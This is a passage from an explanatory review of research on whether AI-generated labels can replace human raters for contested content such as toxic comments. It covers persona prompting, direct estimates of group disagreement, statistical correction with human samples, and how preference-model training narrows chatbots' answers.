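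Much more text is available in German, and *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) used the newer GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. The study looked for hostility to immigrants in comments on the TikTok accounts of German political parties. Raters had to separate hostility toward people from criticism of immigration policy, and their agreement was moderate, with an alpha of 0.43 to 0.49.

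The wording of the task made a large difference. GPT-5.2 called 30.2% of 25,974 comments about immigration hostile when asked for one overall judgment. That share fell to 21.8% when it was asked two separate questions, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays them negatively. Qwen3.5 called 30.6% hostile even with the two questions. People also had trouble agreeing on the single question, with a chance-adjusted agreement of only 0.175 in a pilot.

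Hakimi and colleagues note that the 21.8% is close to the 21.7% of comments that people called hostile in the test set. But they had deliberately given that set a larger share of comments that GPT-5.2 had already called hostile. People would probably have flagged less than 21.7% of the full collection, so GPT-5.2 may be somewhat too strict even with the better wording. An auditor should at least give the model the same questions as the raters. Otherwise, the comparison will confuse the effect of the wording with the difference between the model and people.

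### Whether several models can stand in for several people

If models disagreed with each other about the same comments that divide people, a platform could find contested comments without hiring anyone. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026). The three researchers and 13 models labeled 100 texts for each of 14 political science tasks, such as deciding whether a text concerns taxes or uses moral rhetoric. They all followed the same written rules.

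Two randomly chosen models would give different answers about 8% of the time on texts where the three people agreed, and about 25% of the time on texts where the three people split. A group of 165 crowdworkers also disagreed more about the texts that most divided the models than about those on which the models agreed most.

Models also agreed with people more on tasks where people agreed more with each other. On the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the three people averaged 0.61 with each other, and every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the people averaged 0.28 with each other, and the same models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. Nakamura and colleagues argue that a disagreement between a model and a person shouldn't automatically count as the model's mistake, which seems right when people disagree with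 each other just as often.

This result is compatible with the poor estimates that Ni and colleagues found, because a model can agree well with individual people just by giving the majority answer.

The tasks are also quite different from rating contested harm. For one of them, clearer rules raised agreement among the three people from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached a similar level. Clearer rules can raise agreement about what a text is about. They would do less for the boomer comment, because readers can understand both the joke and the rule and still disagree about how much respect the joke should show old people. And labels from three doctoral students at one university can't show whether models disagree where older and younger readers do, for example.

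Even on the texts that divided people, the models tended to agree with each other. Their disagreement averaged 25%, on a measure where a two-to-one split among three people scores 44%. The texts were selected because they had divided the first panel of people, and a fresh panel would probably have split less often, so the true difference between people and models is likely smaller. The average also doesn't show how many contested texts the models would miss. It could be 25% because half of the texts split the models evenly and the other half didn't split them at all.

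Asking one model many times is cheaper than using 13 models, but it seems to work less well. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 40 answers per comment from each of four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labeled the emotions in each comment. The spread of a model's answers correlated with the spread of the human labels at only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a much smaller model trained on human emotion labels.

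With so few raters, the measure of how contested a comment is will be rough, so even an excellent model would score well below 1. But the small model reached 0.47, which shows that the others missed a good deal of predictable disagreement. In 95% of comparisons in Ni and colleagues' experiments, too, a model's direct estimate of the share of raters predicted which items were contested better than its repeated answers did.

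Using several models doesn't reveal a disagreement that all of them miss. The three models that Brown and colleagues tested generally leaned toward the same groups within each dataset. If group B objects to a joke about it, but every model labels the joke harmless, as group A does, the joke will look uncontested. A platform can estimate how often this happens by counting the comments in its human reference sample on which people disagree but the models don't. It can also check which groups' objections the models missed.

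## Asking a model to predict how people would disagree

A model that labels a joke about group B harmless might still be able to estimate how many members of group B would object to it. Most of the labels compared so far were answers to "Is this toxic?" A platform could instead ask a model, "What percentage of readers over 65 would find this toxic?" If models answer that question well, AI labeling would not have to erase disagreement, and it could even capture views that a panel of three people would miss.

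The table shows the main ways to get a spread of answers from a model, with invented results for the boomer comment.

| Method | What the developer does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | Asks what percentage of a group would call the comment toxic | "45%" |
| Repeated sampling | Asks "Is this toxic?" 40 times and counts the answers | 38 of 40 say "toxic" |
| Answer probabilities | Reads off the probability the model gives to each answer | 0.95 for "toxic" |
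| Persona prompts | Tells the model to answer as a woman of 70, then as a man of 25, and so on | One label per profile |
| Trained predictor | Trains a model on many people's separate ratings | A predicted rating for each rater or group |
| Human correction | Collects human ratings for some comments and measures the AI's error for each group | A corrected average for a whole set of comments |

Repeated sampling and answer probabilities are easy to add to an existing system, but they measure how sure the model is of its own answer, not how people would disagree. Direct estimates of disagreement identified contested items better in Ni and colleagues' experiments.

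### One estimate against several raters

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that a direct estimate can be more accurate than a small panel of people. They want to estimate a group's average rating, here the share of its members who would call a comment toxic if someone asked them all. Nobody observes that share directly. A small panel's estimate is based on the ratings of a few members, a person's guess on the group members they know, and a model's estimate on its training text. Each can be scored by its squared distance from the true share.

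For the average of k estimates, the expected squared error is:

bias² + correlation × variance + (1 − correlation) × variance / k

Bias is how far the estimates are too high or too low on average. Variance measures how much they scatter around their own average, and correlation measures how far they stray in the same direction. Only the last term shrinks as more estimates are added.

Suppose 60% of a group would call the boomer comment toxic. One member's rating is a very rough estimate of that share, because it can only be 0% or 100%. Its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, but ratings from randomly chosen members are unbiased and their errors are uncorrelated. Suppose also that a model's estimates are 20 points too low on average, with a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in percentage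 points.

| Number averaged | Members' own ratings | Model's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 22 |
| 3 | 28 | 22 |
| 5 | 22 | 21 |
| 20 | 11 | 21 |

Here, one model estimate is more accurate than three members and as accurate as five. Asking the model 20 times hardly helps, because most of its error is bias.

Amin and colleagues found a similar pattern in real ratings. They used 120 online comments, each rated by about 55 women and 54 men, and added ratings from about 15 non-binary people per comment. Other people, and models from the GPT, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families, estimated what percentage of each group had found each comment toxic. A single GPT model estimate for women was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

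The GPT models also beat a single person's guess for all three groups. People tended to guess too low, and women were especially inaccurate about men. Amin and colleagues suggest that someone guessing about another group can make two related errors. She may know an unrepresentative set of its members, and she may project her own reaction onto them. If each error lowers her guess by 10 points, the squared error is (0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.04, twice the 0.02 they would contribute separately. A model can make both kinds of error too, but they come from different stages of its training and are less likely to reinforce each other.

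A model that matches three to five raters is useful, since many datasets have no more than that, but this is a low standard for contested comments. When a comment divides people 60 to 40, the split among three random raters differs from the true split by 23 points on average. The models that Ni and colleagues tested were off by 19 to 29 points on contested items, so the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest.

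Human panels' errors also tend to cancel across similar comments, which a test of one comment at a time can't show. Five ratings for each of a hundred comments like the boomer one make 500 ratings, enough to estimate the average share to within about two points. A model that makes the same error on all hundred could still be 20 points off. A model's direct estimate is therefore better evidence about a single comment than a tiny panel is, but a weaker replacement for a large collection of human ratings.

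An estimate for a whole group also leaves disagreement within the group unexplained. If a model estimates that 50% of women object, that suggests women are divided, but not whether older and younger women differ. The platform would have to ask the model about each subgroup, and models are often less accurate about smaller groups.

### Where the estimates get worse

On the DICES conversations, all 16 models that Amin and colleagues tested became less accurate as the target group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latina women. The models also generally made larger errors for less common groups, such as Black raters, than for more common ones, such as white raters.

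Some of this increase may come from the human ratings. Only about 45 of the DICES raters were Black or Latino, so few could have been women with college degrees. If those few happened to be strict, even an accurate model would appear to underestimate how strict their group is. But narrowing the group didn't always increase the error. Several models had a lower error for Gen Z men with no more than a high school education than for Gen Z as a whole, perhaps because the models' training text covers young men well.

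A model can have low error for each group and still fail to predict where the groups disagree. For example, if it gives the same sensible estimate for men and non-binary people, it can be fairly accurate about both while missing every difference between them. For each comment, Amin and colleagues therefore compared the predicted gap between two groups with the actual gap.

The best models predicted the gaps between women's and men's ratings about as well as people did. For men and non-binary people, predictions by people estimating their own group's ratings correlated at 0.31 with the actual gaps. The correlations were only 0.05 to 0.08 for DeepSeek-R1 32B, Qwen3 32B with reasoning, and GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort. Only GPT-5.1 at low or moderate effort came close to people. A correlation of 0.31 is weak, though the small number of non-binary raters probably lowered the scores of both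 people and models. A platform that wants to find comments on which these groups disagree shouldn't rely on people's or models' predictions.

Reasoning in writing before answering could make estimates worse. One comment included the words "MEN ARE TRASH". Qwen3 32B reasoned that the comment was aimed at men, not at non-binary people, and estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find it toxic, but 89% did. Amin and colleagues use the term "criterion drift" for this shift from estimating how people would vote to applying the definition of toxicity. Ni and colleagues saw DeepSeek-R1 focus similarly on the written guidelines.

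Criterion drift can also improve an estimate by accident. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B predicted an average share of 79% among non-binary people. The true average was 63%, so the lower figures it gave after reasoning were closer. Qwen3 32B already averaged 61% without reasoning, and reasoning made it less accurate. Adding definitions of the toxicity levels to the prompt generally helped the open GPT models, but adding three worked examples made GPT-5.1 less accurate. Developers therefore have to test the exact prompt and reasoning setting on human ratings.

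### Answering as a member of a group

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a person with a stated background. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026), for instance, adds a "Personal background" line to a question about whether a text is hateful. Developers hope that a set of such profiles will produce the same spread of answers as a diverse panel.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested whether giving a model a profile brings its ratings closer to those of the group the profile describes. They gave 23 open models texts that people had rated for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each of the five possible ratings. They then compared these probabilities with the matching group's ratings.

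They compared the whole spread of ratings because averages can hide disagreement. For example, four men and four women rated an angry Reddit comment about men who legislate on women's bodies. Both groups had the same average rating. The men all chose the second or third point on the scale, but two women chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle and one chose "very offensive".

Models given no profile generally matched white raters better than Black or Asian raters, and college graduates better than people with a high school education. Adding profiles to models tuned to follow instructions, the kind used in chatbots, made little difference on average, but it improved the match for white people and men and worsened it for Black people, Asian people and women.

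The harm was greatest for offensiveness, the task closest to moderation. The table shows how far each group's average rating differed from the overall human average, and how far the group's profile shifted the instruction-tuned models' ratings. Both are percentages of the scale's length.

| Group | Actual difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Black | +5.2 | +8.0 |
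| Asian | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Men | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Women | +0.3 | +3.9 |

The profile for Black raters shifted the models' ratings in the right direction, but by about 1.5 times the real difference. The profile for women created a difference that barely existed among the human raters. Profiles that combined race and gender did not fix the problem, and the profile of a Black woman worsened the match with human ratings more than any other. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile activates a stereotype of how a group reacts.

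How much a profile harms the match also depends on whether the model's ratings start above or below people's. Models already rated offensiveness higher than people did, so the more a profile raised their ratings, the worse the match became. They rated politeness too low, so profiles that raised those ratings often improved the match. But only five of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed. A profile can therefore improve the match by correcting a general error, without making the model any better at predicting how the group differs.

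Profiles helped language models much more consistently before instruction tuning, so the tuning may be one source of the problem. Amin and colleagues found a related trade-off in direct estimates for women. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, instruction tuning cut the variance to about a thirtieth but raised the average bias from 1 point to 10. A single estimate from the tuned model was still more accurate than one from the untuned model, but repeated estimates clustered around the wrong figure.

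Steady answers also make a group look more uniform than it is. When Occhipinti and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer as a woman, it assigned an 84% probability to "not offensive at all" for the comment that had divided the four women. Four ratings are too few to show how women in general divide, but instruction-tuned models usually concentrated their answers on one or two points of the scale. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) warned that models used in place of human participants can misrepresent identity groups and flatten them in this way.

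### Adding attributes and changing the question

Giving a model more of a person's demographic attributes does not always improve its predictions. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the recorded attributes in five datasets, using five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. On Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, four of the models agreed best with people when the prompt included one to three attributes, and the fifth, DeepSeek, did best with no profile. Mistral's chance-adjusted agreement rose from 0.276 with no profile to 0.323 with sexual orientation or gender identity plus politics. The full set of eight attributes never worked best, and it significantly reduced agreement for most models.

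The comparison exaggerates the advantage of short profiles. Eight attributes allow 56 combinations of three but only one of all eight, so the best three-attribute prompt was more likely to score well by luck. A developer who searches for the best combination should confirm it on comments not used in the search. The results also varied by task. On offensiveness, race was the only attribute that helped any model, and three of the five models did best with no profile.

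How strongly an attribute divided the human raters didn't predict whether it would help a model predict their ratings. Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest that the groups within an attribute must also associate broadly the same words with toxicity, so that a simple prompt can capture the remaining difference. Their evidence is correlational, and some of the correlations are based on only five attributes. Demographics only weakly predict an individual's ratings, so even a well-chosen profile leaves most of the variation between people unexplained.

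Asking the model to predict a group's reaction may work better than asking it to role-play a member. Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, compared the two using Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral's Nemo 12B and Qwen 3 14B on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. In one version, the model answered as a woman. In the other, it took the role of a man and predicted whether women would find the comment hateful. When Llama predicted women's reactions, its agreement with the majority of women was 0.44, compared with 0.17 when it answered as a man. Its agreement with the majority of men rose from 0.03 to 0.43. Nemo barely improved, and Qwen's results were inconsistent.

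The next table shows how much the two groups in each pair agreed with each other, adjusted for chance. If a model captured their disagreement, its figures should be close to the human ones.

| Groups | People | Llama role-playing | Llama predicting | Nemo role-playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| White and Black | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
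| Liberal and conservative | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Straight and gay | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Nemo looks best here, except on politics, but in the separate test of predictions, its role-played answers matched the other group's actual majority no better than chance. Two simulated groups can disagree as often as real ones do, but about the wrong comments. A platform that checked only the overall amount of disagreement would miss this.

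Llama predicted smaller differences between men and women than the real groups showed. Piot and Parapar warn that this may reflect flattening rather than greater accuracy. Noise in the human labels could also explain the smaller differences, since the corpus has few raters per comment and a group's "majority" can be one person. None of the three models passed all of Piot and Parapar's tests, which also examined whether ratings changed when a comment targeted the rater's own group. The models are small, so a developer should test a larger one before ruling it out. In another study, Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) found that personas lowered models' confidence but brought them no closer to people's hate speech ratings.

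### Models trained on separate ratings

A developer with enough human ratings can train a model to predict who would object. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such models, describes Jury Learning, a 2022 system by Gordon and colleagues that predicts individual raters' votes from the text, the rater and the rater's demographics. A platform can then choose a jury, for example by giving half the seats to readers over 65, and predict how it would vote on the boomer comment.

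The most useful information about raters varies between systems, so developers can't assume that what worked for one dataset will work for another. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), adding either demographics or survey answers improved predictions of individual ratings by 10%, while adding rater ID numbers made them slightly worse. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues found ID numbers much more useful than demographics.

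Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026) built DiADEM, a model that learns how much weight to give each demographic trait. Its training penalizes errors in the predicted amount of disagreement as well as in the ratings. On DICES, its predictions of disagreement correlated with the actual disagreement at 0.75, and it substantially outperformed models given only a prompt. This is encouraging for a platform that wants to find contested comments, but the correlation doesn't show whether the model correctly predicted which side each group took.

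DiADEM gave the most weight to race and age, both on DICES and on a set of political offense ratings. The weights show which traits helped the model predict, but not why people disagreed. Because DICES has so few raters, the model may also have used the profiles to recognize individuals, as in Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues' experiment.

*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) describes another system, SAJ-MTL, which predicts how members of one racial group would rate a comment about another. The system has a shared component that reads the comment, one component for each group of raters, and one for each group that a comment might target, and it adds their contributions together. With ten groups of raters and ten targets, it needs 20 group components instead of a separate one for each of the 100 pairings, so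 it can learn about pairings that have few examples.

Gupta and colleagues tested it on judgments by people from the group each comment was about. The table gives F1 scores averaged across groups for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus.

| System | Target identified by people | Target identified by software |
|---|---|---|
| SAJ-MTL, keeping every rating | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SAJ-MTL, one majority label per group | 0.64 | 0.57 |
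| Rater's group added to the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Target group only | 0.49 | 0.45 |

Using information about both raters and targets clearly helped. Keeping disagreement within each group added only one or two points, which is close to the variation between training runs. The system also had a smaller maximum gap between groups in the share of hateful comments it caught, at 17 points compared with 23 for the best alternative. An F1 score of 0.65 still leaves many errors, and a platform would normally get the lower scores, because real posts aren't marked with their targets.

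SAJ-MTL also lets the platform decide, after training, whose view counts. For the joke that 30% of group A and 90% of group B call toxic, weighting the groups by size gives 48% and the label "not toxic", while counting only group B gives 90% and the label "toxic". The platform can change its policy without collecting new labels, and outsiders can see and challenge the weights. But the system outputs only a single label, so the platform has to store the separate predictions if it wants a record of the disagreement.

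### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ratings

Human ratings can also correct AI labels without training a new model. Suppose an AI's labels imply that people over 50 find 30% of a site's comments offensive. The site asks people over 50 to rate a random sample, and they call 12 percentage points more of those comments offensive than the AI does. The simplest correction adds the difference:

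30% + 12% = 42%

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) extended this kind of correction to several groups at once. The method starts with a random sample of human ratings and uses it to identify which groups the AI predicts badly. It then collects more ratings from those groups, and gives less weight to ratings that were more likely to be collected, so the extra sampling doesn't distort the result.

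They tested GPT-5.2 on 1,000 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, using 200 of the ratings for correction. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | All age groups | People aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.2, a few examples | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.2, persona prompts | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| Correction, random human sample | 3.9 | 5.6 |
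| Correction, extra ratings from poorly predicted groups | 6.0 | 5.2 |

The correction removed most of the error. Choosing raters adaptively slightly improved the estimate for older people but made the average across age groups worse, so a simple random sample may be enough unless the platform is especially worried about one group. The margins of error from both corrections contained the true value in 95% of trials, compared with only 13% for the margins around persona answers.

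Correction helps less when the AI labels are already fairly accurate. On politeness, GPT-5.2 was off by 7 to 8 points on average before correction and by between 6 and 7 after it. The main results also include no comparison with the 200 human ratings used alone, so they show that AI labels need correcting, but not how much the AI adds once a researcher has those ratings.

For a moderator, the biggest limitation is that the method corrects an average over many comments. It can show that older readers find 42% of comments offensive when the AI labels imply 30%, but it can't identify which comments the AI got wrong. A site could use it to report how much offensive content different groups see, but not to find out whether older readers would object to the boomer comment.

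### Consent, standing and changing views

Even if a model could predict every group's ratings perfectly, the people in those groups wouldn't have agreed to take part. Someone who joins a panel can learn how the platform will use the answers, refuse a question or withdraw, but no one can opt out of a prediction about people of their age or race. A platform could also cite that prediction as support from people it never consulted. Amin and colleagues warn against using such estimates to justify decisions about groups that lack adequate representation.

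A prediction also doesn't give anyone standing, meaning a recognized right to be heard and to demand an answer. A panel of older readers could complain that "toxic" is the wrong question, or ask why the site allows jokes about their deaths but not about other people's. A predicted 80% gives them no way to do either, and it lacks the authority that Coyne gives to a representative panel's vote. Amin and colleagues accept that people affected by high-stakes decisions may need to judge for themselves, even where a model's estimate would be more accurate.

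Predictions also go out of date. If a harmless phrase becomes a coded insult for old people, or a community starts to reclaim a slur, new human ratings can reveal the change within days. A model will keep giving estimates based on older text and ratings until someone updates it, and its steady answers will give no sign that opinion has changed.

A model that was accurate when the platform adopted it therefore still needs checking against new ratings. If 20 members of a group rate 50 recent comments every few months, each round produces 1,000 ratings and costs about $100 to $450 at the rates paid in the studies described earlier. A check with 20 raters can easily miss a ten-point shift on a single comment, but it would usually detect a thirty-point shift.

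## Following the lost disagreement into the trained model

Labels affect users only through the systems trained on them, so the disagreement missing from AI labels matters much only if it changes how a filter or chatbot behaves. A filter can learn to predict the share of raters who object to a comment, so its score can reflect their disagreement. Chatbots usually learn from labels through a preference model, and disagreement can disappear both when that model learns to score responses and when the chatbot is then trained to produce higher-scoring ones.

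### What a preference model learns from a split vote

A preference model gives each reply a score. Under the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores determines what share of raters should prefer the higher-scoring reply:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

Training adjusts the scores until the predicted shares match the labels. If a share p of the labels favors one reply, the best fit is:

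gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose 60% of people prefer a joke about pension forms to the one about boomers. The gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. If 95% prefer an apology to a threat, the gap is 2.94. The table shows how the two gaps change under different kinds of label.

| Labels | Apology or threat (95% agree) | Two pension jokes (60% agree) |
|---|---|---|
| Full human shares | 2.94 | 0.41 |
| Majority votes of three, over many similar pairs | 4.92 | 0.61 |
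| AI labels clamped at 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| AI hard labels, always the same | No limit | No limit |

Majority votes exaggerate the score gap in both the agreed case and the contested one, but the two gaps still differ because different panels reach different verdicts on similar jokes. Clamped labels, which Anthropic used in 2022 when its feedback model reasoned before answering, make the two cases look alike. With hard labels that never vary, a larger gap always fits better. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a penalty on large scores because without one, a best fit may not exist. The size of the gap then depends on the penalty, or on when the developer stops training, not on how many people agreed.

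The last two rows assume that the AI reaches the same verdict on every similar pair. If Anthropic's randomly drawn principles led it to favor the forms joke in only 80% of those pairs, the average clamped label would be 0.56 and the gap would be 0.24. The remaining uncertainty would come from the wording of the principles, not from disagreement among readers.

### How training sharpens a preference

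In the next stage, the developer rewards the chatbot for high-scoring replies and penalizes it for drifting from the model it started as. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out where this leads when there are two possible replies. If β is the weight of the penalty and training fully succeeds, the chance of each reply is proportional to:

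starting chance × p^(1/β)

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the formula raises the odds that people prefer one reply over another to the tenth power. If the two jokes start out equally likely, odds of 1.5 to 1 in favor of the forms joke become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The table shows how often the trained chatbot would give the preferred reply.

| Penalty weight | 60% prefer it | 80% prefer it | 95% prefer it |
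|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.9999% | Practically always |

The result also depends on the starting model. If it told the boomer joke ten times as often as the forms joke, the trained chatbot would tell the forms joke 85% of the time instead of 98%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without any penalty for departing from the starting model, the chatbot would give only the top-scoring reply.

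Faithful soft labels therefore don't keep a chatbot's answers varied. At a weight of 0.1, the true human share and a clamped AI label for the forms joke both give that joke a 98% chance. If the AI favored the boomer joke instead, that joke would get the 98%. Clamping does more damage in the agreed case, where it would leave the threat a 2% chance, compared with about one in six trillion under the true shares. Larger gaps produce more sharpening, which also explains why Anthropic's chatbot gave more extreme responses without clamping.

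Real training doesn't fully reach this ideal, and some sharpening is useful. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in Anthropic's preference data, much of it probably random error. If the 40% who chose the boomer joke had clicked carelessly, a model that told the other joke 98% of the time would be closer to what people want than one that told it 60% of the time. Users may also be happy to get the most popular joke every time. The narrowing is more serious when users ask whether the boomer comment is offensive and nearly every answer takes the same side.

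Developers can change the penalty. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes one that makes the chatbot's answers match the preference model's shares. Slocum and colleagues split the usual penalty into one part that controls variety and another that keeps the chatbot close to its starting model. In theory, this can reproduce a 60/40 split, but in their experiments a setting between proportional answers and ordinary training worked best.

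### Pooled preferences as a Borda count

A preference model has to give each reply a single score, even though raters want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, if raters compare pairs drawn evenly from all the candidates, the scores rank the replies by Borda count. In their version, this voting rule ranks each option by the average share of voters who prefer it to each alternative.

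Suppose the candidates are the boomer joke, the forms joke and a refusal to joke about pensions, and 60% of raters rank them in that order. The other 40% rank the forms joke first, the refusal second and the boomer joke last.

| Reply | Preferred to the other two by | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Boomer joke | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Forms joke | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% and 0% | 20% |

The forms joke wins, although 60% of raters prefer the boomer joke to it. If the developer leaves out the refusal, the boomer joke wins by 60 to 40. The forms joke may be a sensible compromise, but whether it wins depends on which replies the developer offered.

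A Borda count also leaves out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college advice chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. If reading about the grants costs 80% of users one point of benefit and gives the other 20% a gain of 20 points, the average gain is 3.2 points. Yet 80% of comparisons favor replies that leave the grants out, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The researchers add that favoring whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. Pooling does little harm when the differences between raters are random noise that affects all replies alike.

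The theorem applies to anything that influences the labels but is hidden from the preference model. In Anthropic's 2022 method, that includes which of the 16 principles the program drew. The preference model would therefore combine the principles roughly as if they were 16 voters, and people's disagreements would affect the result only to the extent that the principles happened to reproduce them.

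Siththaranjan and colleagues also built preference models that estimate a range of scores for each reply, which is wider where the labels conflict. They tested these models on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary preference model scored a harmful reply above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. Scoring replies by the low end of their range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Tracking conflicting labels can therefore make a chatbot safer, even if nobody wants its answers to vary.

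### Filters and chatbots trained on different people's ratings

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) provides the best direct evidence that the choice of raters changes a filter. Three pools of Americans (one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool that was neither) rated the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. Five people from each pool rated every comment. The researchers then trained one classifier per pool to predict the share of that pool's raters who found a comment toxic.

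The next table shows how well the classifiers did on three existing test sets. Each figure is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Classifier | HateCheck | Civil Comments | Synthetic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ pool | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| African American pool | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
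| Control pool | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Perspective, for comparison | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

No single pool's classifier scored best on every test set. Other raters had labeled the test sets, as Goyal and colleagues point out, so the scores can't show which classifier best reflects what LGBTQ or African American readers think.

Individual comments show the effect more clearly. One writer supported "the LGBT cause" and rejected the idea that gay marriage is a sin. The control classifier gave this comment 0.52 and the LGBTQ classifier gave it 0.12, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would hide it or keep it depending on who rated the training data. But the LGBTQ classifier was not right every time. It gave 0.73 to another comment that also seems to defend gay people, which the control classifier scored at 0.39.

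These comments were among those on which the classifiers differed most. The pools' ratings were similar overall, with the control raters' odds of calling a comment toxic only 4% lower than the LGBTQ raters'. People supplied all the labels in this experiment, but training works the same way whatever the source of the labels, so a classifier trained on AI labels would presumably learn the AI's judgments too.

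*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of handling disagreement when training chatbots. The researchers trained seven models of different designs on ratings that 1,095 people in the United States and Germany gave to 1,761 chatbot responses. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote. Part of that improvement could come from having more data, because each response had about three ratings and keeping them all gave a model roughly three times as many to learn from. A less toxic chatbot also doesn't necessarily represent more views. The experiment compared groups of people and ways of combining their ratings, but it didn't compare people's ratings with AI ratings.

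### Evidence that trained models give narrower answers

Early work on this question was about politics. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuned language models leaned left in their political opinions, according to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026). Those models are long out of date, and later studies covered a wider range of answers.

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They measured similarity on a scale where responses to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request averaged above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. For "Write a metaphor about time", most models compared time to a river, and many of the rest compared it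 to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other. Among pairs of responses that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains unexplained. Without human answers to the same requests, no one can tell how much of it is unusual. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of the metaphors for time used a river, but the others were varied, and changing the prompt alone increased the variety.

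Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare models with people in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among replies that expressed different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone who is grieving. People in every country were divided. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies leaned toward secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the human preferences.

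Disagreement can be lost before anyone labels anything, because developers usually ask raters to choose among replies that a model has written. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies from a model, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. A religious rater who sees four secular replies can't register a preference for a religious one. Asking for four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. The researchers used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 human comparisons.

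Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each response and found that preference models' scores tracked the average rating less well where people disagreed. Part of this effect may be statistical, because responses that divide people tend to have average ratings near the middle, which leaves less variation to predict.

### AI labels or the training method?

Jiang and colleagues do not settle what causes the repetition. The training method contributes, as Slocum and colleagues showed by training the same model on the same human comparisons with different penalties. The model kept writing stories about a "Dr. Amelia" when trained with the usual penalty, but produced a wider range of names and plots when trained with theirs.

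The text a model imitates also matters. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the variety of answers from Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published versions from each stage of training. The models first imitate example answers, then learn from preferences between answers, and finally learn from rewards for meeting checkable goals, such as solving a math problem. The table gives the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the original model's variety.

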